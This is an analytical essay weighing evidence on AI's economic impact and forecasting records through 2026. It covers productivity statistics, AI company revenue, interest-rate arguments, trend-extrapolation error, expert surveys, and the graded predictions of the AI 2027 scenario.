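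AI has probably contributed little to the rise in capital's share so far. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites an estimate that AI may have cut labour's share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. Before ChatGPT's release, capital's share was already rising by that much every two to eight months, at the pace Nordhaus measured.

The tests are open to challenge. Stanford leaves out the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. Machines might pile up before they are useful, which would raise the ratio, but once they run the economy each one should produce more, which would lower it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that reaches infinite output even if machines start as poor substitutes for workers, because data from production keep improving the machines until they can take over the tasks. In such an economy, a low elasticity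 of substitution today would not rule out infinite output later.

### Why output may lag behind ability

In 1987 Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation now known as the Solow paradox. American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s, then slowed again. Not finding AI's effects in the statistics so far is therefore weak evidence that they will never appear there.

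One explanation for such delays is the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit, and five of them spend a year reorganising the work around AI. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity drops by 5%, although the firm has built something valuable that accountants don't count. If output then rises to 110, measured productivity rises by 16%, which overstates the improvement as much as the first year understated it. People can use this explanation to excuse any disappointing figure, so it is more useful if they say in advance when the upturn should come.

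Bottlenecks are a harder obstacle to overcome. The journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang imagine an economy that produces think-pieces and buildings. If AI speeds up the writing a hundredfold but does nothing for construction, the economy might only double, because think-pieces can't replace buildings. They note that trend growth in income per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of electricity and computers.

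In the extreme case where AI does a share s of all tasks at no cost, every task is essential, and people move to whatever tasks are left, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Automating half of all tasks doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. If AI takes over one more percentage point of tasks each year, growth accelerates. Output rises by 2% when the share goes from 50% to 51%, by 11% from 90% to 91%, and by 100% from 98% to 99%.

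Ramani and Wang use bottlenecks to argue against explosive growth, and if the last tasks to be automated involve plumbing or hospital wards, AI may be stuck at some s well below 1 for a long time. But by the same arithmetic, calm growth figures are weak evidence of how close full automation is, because output would look ordinary for most of the way there and then take off, even with no change in the pace of automation. Bottlenecks constrain real economies less than this arithmetic implies, since people can often do without a task that has become expensive.

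### What the figures for 2026 show

Adoption figures show how many people have tried AI but don't measure how much work it does. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports one estimate that usage rose from about 30% at the end of 2024 to 36% a year later, while only about 13% of working-age adults used AI every day.

The share of working hours spent using AI, which rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, is more useful for judging the effect on output. If AI made people a third more productive in those hours, it would have raised output per hour across the economy by about 1.9%, with only half a percentage point coming from the latest rise. Ordinary fluctuations could easily mask an effect of that size. Averages may also hide the important cases. Many businesses still use AI in minimal ways, according to Fortune (2026),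 but the economist Erik Brynjolfsson has found a small group of "power users" who hand whole processes to AI agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks.

American productivity has been growing quickly. Output per hour rose by 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the asset manager GSFM's note *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026). Brynjolfsson thinks AI is causing the revival. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics makes a similar case in Fortune, pointing out that output in information and communications technology rose in late 2025 while employment in the sector fell.

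GSFM doubts it. Productivity is output divided by hours, and employment had hardly grown, so any growth in output counted as productivity growth. Much of that output growth came from building data centres, which adds a lot to output but employs few people. This is an effect of spending on AI rather than using it, and it ends when construction ends. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Phil Luck looks at multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that neither labour nor capital accounts for. He finds that slower growth in labour is enough to explain the entire pickup in productivity, which leaves the contribution of technology slightly negative.

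Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab whose tracker finds no break in productivity. That finding is compatible with his position, since one good year can be real and still fall within the normal range. For now the sceptics have the stronger case. They only have to show that the figures would look much the same if AI did nothing.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than anything in the national accounts. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because customers have to pay. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

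Todd points out that this apparent change of slope may come from adding two steady trends. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company earns 9 and triples every year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. (Hanson's hunters and farmers speed up the world economy in the same way.) The acceleration lasts only until the faster company makes up most of the total, and that company's own growth has to slow at some point. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of 81 times, which Todd thinks is unlikely to last because there isn't enough computing power.

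Jessica and Jonathan Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five biggest-spending American technology firms put $380 billion into capital projects in 2025 and are forecast to spend about double that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. From this spending, the Wachters infer that the firms are betting on a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The spending is strong evidence that executives expect such a boom, but weaker evidence that they are right.

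Todd also watches the price of renting AI chips, which used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If AI could do the work of office staff, chips should become far more expensive, because one chip can run several AI workers at once and each would do work that companies now pay a person to do. A chip shortage would also raise the price, so a few months of increases are only weak evidence that AI can do this work.

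### Do interest rates show that investors expect transformative AI?

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people believe transformative AI is coming. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save, so rates should rise in that case too.

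The Euler equation makes this precise. Someone who saves a dollar gives up a little enjoyment now for 1 + r dollars next year. They should keep adjusting their savings until the two are worth the same to them, which happens when

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − p)

Here ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, p is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. We set ρ = 1% and γ = 1.

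| Expectation | Growth | Extinction risk per year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0 | 31% |
| Likely catastrophe | 2% | 10% | 14% |

With γ = 2, explosive growth would take the rate to 71%. These numbers are so large that one might expect even a little belief in transformative AI to be obvious in the bond market.

A small chance of explosive growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% in five years, and otherwise expect business as usual. A ten-year bond is worth much less to them if the jump happens, but they price it by averaging over both cases, so its yield is 3.8%, compared with 3.0% if they expected no jump. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily move yields by that much. With a 50% chance of the jump,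 the yield would be 7.6%, which would be hard to miss. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't confidently expect explosive growth within a decade, but poor evidence about whether they give it a 10% chance.

Stanford's tracker describes the ten-year real rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. It rated this as neutral in an earlier version and as mild evidence by July 2026. Heavy corporate borrowing for data centres also pushes rates up, so the rise could reflect that borrowing.

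Looking at the days around AI releases removes some of the other influences on bond yields. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied major releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term American yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the Euler equation, that would mean investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But a release moves prices only if it differs from what investors expected, so an impressive model that fell short of the rumours could lower yields. There were also few releases, and other news arrived in the weeks after them.

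A deeper problem with the argument is that the equation describes one typical person who shares in the growth. A worker who expects AI to take their job while shareholders get rich has good reason to save more, which pushes rates down. If enough savers think this way, yields could fall because people take transformative AI seriously.

It is also unclear who would correct the market if it were wrong. Investors who foresee explosive growth can bet on higher rates, but the bet pays off when they are about to be rich anyway, and it pays nothing if humanity goes extinct. They might also have to hold it at a loss for years. Chow and his co-authors can fairly answer that anyone who expects either outcome should at least borrow and spend more now, which would raise rates even without such bets. Few people seem to be doing so on a noticeable scale, and some who say they expect transformative AI within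 a few years still pay into their pensions.

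## How well have advance predictions done, and which tests remain?

Interest rates reveal investors' expectations only indirectly, but many people have published AI forecasts with dates and numbers, and some of those dates have passed. Most forecasters in 2025 underestimated how quickly AI would gain abilities. They were more accurate about the wider economy, which they expected to change little.

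### How fast should a forecast go wrong?

The simplest way to forecast is to extend the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far off such forecasts usually are, using cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They picked a past date, estimated the trend from the few years before it, extended that trend, and compared the result with what happened. Repeating this gave them more than 6,000 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

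They treated each technology as a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks don't wear off, so a bad year leaves the technology permanently behind. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

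The τ in the last bracket comes from new shocks accumulating. The τ²/m comes from small errors in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. The fraction in the middle corrects for having to estimate K as well, and matters only when m is small.

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, a drift of about −10% a year and a K of 0.15. METR's time horizon, by contrast, has about six yearly steps from 2019 to 2025 and grows by 1.86 doublings a year. We can assume its K is one doubling, roughly what Farmer and Lafond's data suggest for something improving this fast, since faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks.

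| Years ahead | Time horizon: typical error in level | In date | Solar price: typical error in level | In date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6× | 9 months | 1.2× | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 15× | 2.1 years | 1.5× | 3.7 years |
| 10 | 100× | 3.6 years | 1.7× | 5.6 years |

The short AI series is far worse for forecasting the level but better for forecasting the date, because the level changes so much each year. Someone who extends the trend ten years could easily be wrong about the level by a factor of 100 and still be only three or four years early or late.

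In Farmer and Lafond's tests, squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good years tended to follow good years. They also left out the 13 of their original 66 technologies that showed no clear improvement over their full record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to leave out, so the results probably make extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is.

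The formula also assumes that the drift never changes. If the horizon's doubling time fell from 196 days to 89, then after two years the horizon would be 4.5 doublings above the old trend, more than twice the typical error of 2.1. After five years it would be 11 doublings above, compared with a typical error of 3.9. Farmer and Lafond found changes of slope in their data, but these were not large or frequent enough to make extrapolation useless.

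Extrapolating from trends has failed badly elsewhere. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount that the American historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal extraction doubled and generalized this into a law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that the pace of technology would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

### What researchers predicted, and what they thought the question was

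The best-known surveys of AI researchers began in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Grace's team asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about "full automation of labor", which AI Impacts defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines *could be built* to do the work better and more cheaply.

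The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks and neither definition requires employers to buy the machines. But the researchers put an even chance of full automation 122 years away, far later than high-level machine intelligence. In the 2023 round the dates were still 69 years apart, with full automation in 2116 and high-level machine intelligence in 2047. Perhaps people imagine particular jobs when they read "occupation", and think of everything that makes those jobs awkward to automate.

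The analysis also adds some uncertainty. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The analysts then fit a complete curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement calls.

Researchers' forecasts of human-level machine intelligence barely changed for years. In a late 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though there were too few of them to rule out chance. The 2022 survey again gave 2060, but a year later the date was 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation was 48 years earlier. Nobody can check these dates yet, but forecasts that shift this much in a year can't be very precise.

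One prediction about an AI milestone can now be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median guess was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. An OpenAI model produced a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median guess.

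### Forecasting panels and benchmarks

Professional forecasters did not do much better on mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that comes to about 8% by the end of 2026. Todd, a panel member, gave 7% by the end of 2027.

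This miss alone wouldn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, since events with an 8% chance sometimes happen, but most of its other capability forecasts missed in the same direction. The table shows several forecasts that Todd and others have scored. Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were well above the panel's averages, so most panellists missed by more.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
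|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) score, end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest survey) | 81% |
| Share of work done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
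| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | not large (most forecasters) | not large |

SWE-bench Verified is the exception. The website AI Digest ran the survey behind that forecast, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses it. Scores on the benchmark had already reached 72% in early 2025, and scores that follow an S-curve rise more slowly near the top, so people who expected the earlier pace to continue were bound to predict too high a score.

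Todd blames his misses on two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast about halfway between the old pace and the new one. The new pace continued, so those forecasts were too low. He also underestimated how quickly steady progress on a logarithmic scale raises a benchmark score.

The leaders of AI companies did well in his scoring, though they were somewhat too optimistic. Anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. This counts slightly against dismissing those promises as marketing. Still, many of the scored questions concern mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest.

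### Extending the time horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll on METR's time horizon. When the poll opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

The old doubling time of 204 days, which ignores the recent speed-up, gives 3.6 hours, almost exactly what the panel forecast. A doubling time of 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, would have given nearly six hours. On 8 May, before the poll closed, METR listed Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had announced that model two weeks before the poll opened, so the panellists had some warning.

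Even a correct forecast of METR's time horizon can mislead people about other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had previously expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, horizons seem two or three times shorter than METR's.

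Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives more weight to that second gap. Using data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI, he finds that the length of real tasks AI can do at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or AI 2027 would suggest. The Redwood author thought the gap was not growing quickly, while Naam thinks it widens every month. Naam's data is newer, but four months is a short period, and he had little data from Anthropic, where progress may have been fastest. Both think the METR trend overstates what AI can do with ordinary company work.

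### How did AI 2027 do?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already known for his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who missed the date on that essay could take it for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. This is an achievement, but people noticed Kokotajlo because the essay turned out well, and nobody has counted the similar essays that didn't.

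Todd describes AI 2027 as the group's *modal* forecast, meaning the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecasts. If events run somewhat slower than the scenario, that wouldn't prove the group wrong.

AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the forecast pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario predicted that companies would reach that level by June. Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. AI's help with research was well behind the forecast, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

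The group got 65% by averaging by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%. The time horizon was on pace according to the group's model, but at two thirds of the pace according to the graph it originally published, which contained an error. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who did the grading, thought 75% was closer for the whole set.

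At 65% of the predicted pace, the events forecast for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, the group favored a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The measure that had lagged behind the scenario then moved five months ahead of it. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, the group calculated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 was 1.9, but it covered only software research, while the 1.7 covers all progress, including gains from buying more chips. If software and chips contributed equally and AI sped up only software, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast to produce an overall factor of 1.7.

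Revenue was also higher than predicted. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion a year in September 2026, whereas AI 2027 predicted $38 billion for the leading company at that point.

### Were forecasts about society any better?

When forecasts of AI capability were wrong, AI usually did things earlier than predicted. Forecasts about society have a more mixed record. Money and workplace use came earlier than predicted. Personal assistants that order dinner or manage a budget struggled to find users in 2025, as AI 2027 had predicted. Output and employment have hardly changed, as most forecasters predicted.

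That last success deserves only modest credit. "No large effect within two years" is a safe forecast for almost any technology, and someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2028 would have made it too. Its success is mainly evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now.

### Two forecasts from 2026 that are decades apart

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The milestone it cares most about is the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has reached when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November, every author thought it would likely happen in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down.

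The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave far later dates that spring for a different milestone.

| | AI Futures Project | The institute's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on 90% of their tasks, at up to five times the cost of a person |
| Asked | November 2026 | April–May 2026 |
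| Assumes | No large deliberate slowdown | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecast | 35–65% before 2028 | Even odds by 2050, 25% by 2039 |

The definitions explain less than one might hope. The panel's milestone requires less ability, since beating nine professionals in ten is easier than beating the best. But the product must be on sale at a limited price, so an AI kept for a company's internal use wouldn't count, and most panellists must agree that the product exists. These conditions might add a few years.

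Accounting for the assumptions widens the gap. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Allowing for the 20% chance that they would not lowers the probability by 2039 to about 20% and moves the even-odds date to the late 2050s.

The polling dates also matter, because the panel answered before AI solved Navier–Stokes and before METR's assessment. But the institute asked some questions twice, and over the nine months to spring 2026 experts raised their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Kokotajlo's group moved its forecast by a year or two in response to the autumn's news. If the panel moved as far, its forecast would still be decades later than the group's. Most of the gap therefore seems to be a real difference in belief.

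The same poll includes a forecast closer to transformative AI. Experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. That is well above the roughly 20% for the AGI milestone. Some of the difference arises because the first figure is an average and the second is a median. Some panellists may also think that AI can transform the world without matching professionals at everything, or the wording of the questions may again have affected the answers.

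People who saw the same evidence in the same month still disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people were only catching up with news they should have absorbed months earlier. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who had long argued that progress would be gradual, now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause.

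### How much weight should the November update get?

The AI Futures Project's model had failed badly just before the update. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If a rival model had given that outcome 40%, the result would favour the rival by at least 10 to 1. The group looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion.

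One of the group's new estimates nevertheless uses the old model, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's figure, and gives a median of February 2027. I would be wary of this estimate, because if a model gave the present almost no chance, the few runs that reached it may have done so for the wrong reasons. The group's simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028 and probably deserve more weight, though they still depend on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or on Anthropic's own reports about its staff and code.

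Such updates have also changed direction before. During 2025, the group's forecasts moved to later dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, but this forecast was out of date three months later.

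### Tests that people named beforehand

A prediction is a better test if its author says in advance what would count against it. Steve Newman did this at the start of 2025 in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. He described the slowest and fastest paths he could defend to AI that can replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, and looked for where the two paths differ.

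On the slow path, AI keeps getting better at problems with clear answers but not at messy ones. It makes AI researchers only about twice as productive, and by 2035 it has changed the world about as much as smartphones did. On the fast path, the training methods that worked for mathematics also work for tasks without a right answer. Agents become hard to trick and reliable enough to run for hours, adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts, and a breakthrough as important as reasoning models arrives roughly once a year. Newman wrote that if the world was on the fast path, many of these signs should show major progress in 2025 and nearly all of them in 2026. Even on that path, he had trouble imagining such AI before the end of 2028.

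He thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, and doubted that outsiders would see it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* is a pilot study from August 2025 on the same question. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, doubling the computing power and halving the amount that the algorithms need quadruples effective compute.

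The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When both groups imagined that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' stayed at about 20%, so seeing this happen would remove most of the disagreement. Success at day-long research tasks would not, because both groups already expected it.

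No result would have made the experts and superforecasters agree about AI's effects on society. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. With 18 participants, the exact figures mean little, but the pattern fits Fisher and Severini's argument that people disagree about AI's future mostly because they hold different views of how technology changes history.

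The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known defenders of a slower timeline, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI's effects will take decades to spread, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly however fast the models improve. High test scores have little bearing on this argument. Newman quotes Narayanan as saying that the hard problems for AI tend to be those that benchmarks don't measure. Their argument would be much weaker if organisations began to hand over consequential work, with little human supervision, within a year or two of AI becoming able to do it.

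AI 2027 named four things to watch in 2026: studies of how much AI speeds up research, the revenue and value of AI companies, the coding time horizon, and harder benchmarks. It also guessed that, by the end of the year, these would not settle whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. The table combines the lists. "Fast" means AI 2027 or Newman's fast path, and "slow" means his slow path or the normal-technology view.

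| Observation | Fast view | Slow view | Reading by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable mathematics and code | Rapid gains | Rapid gains | Rapid gains, so little evidence either way |
| Work without clear answers | Same methods succeed | Progress stalls | No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee; leans slow |
| AI's effect on AI research | 1.9× for software research by end of 2026 | Researchers at most about 2× as productive, even by 2035 | Anthropic's progress about twice as fast, probably mostly due to AI; leans fast |
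| Leading company's revenue | $55 billion by end of 2026 | Large but uneven gains | About $65 billion in September; leans fast, weakly |
| Time horizon at 80% | About three working weeks by end of 2026 | Tasks beyond a few hours prove hard | Last reading about three hours, in May; series ended |
| Spending on data centres | Keeps multiplying | May pause | Set to roughly double in 2026; leans fast, weakly |
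| Everyday use at work | Spreads past enthusiasts | Slow and uneven | About 13% of working-age adults used AI daily at the end of 2025; leans slow |
| Month-long open-ended research | AI beats researchers | People stay ahead | No published test |

The most spectacular news of 2026 belongs in the first row, which separates the two views least. The third row separates them better. In Newman's slow path, researchers' productivity at most about doubles by 2035. If METR is right that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled mainly because of AI, productivity has already risen well beyond that limit, because progress also depends on computing power and so doubling it takes more than doubling productivity. The readings on messy work and everyday use still look like the slow path.

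### Why the rows can't be added up

It is tempting to count the rows that lean one way and treat each as a separate vote. But if the errors in any two indicators have a correlation of r, then n indicators with the same reading are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With six indicators and an r of 0.8, that is 6/5, or 1.2. If each favours the fast view by 5 to 1, the combined ratio is 5^1.2, or about 7 to 1, instead of the 15,000 to 1 that six independent indicators would give.

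Such high correlations are plausible here because benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all depend on the same few models, and revenue pays for the data centres that train the next ones. Forecasts made with different methods can also be wrong together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, and Wright's law, in which they fall with total production. When one forecast was too high or too low, the other usually was too, by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project's six estimates in November could also be wrong together, since most of them start from METR's report or Anthropic's own data.

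Forecasters' views are also correlated. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a group of well-known forecasters and finds that Todd was the only one to move his forecast earlier during 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters read the same announcements and one another's posts, so a dozen of them changing their minds in the same month may provide little more evidence than a single piece of news.
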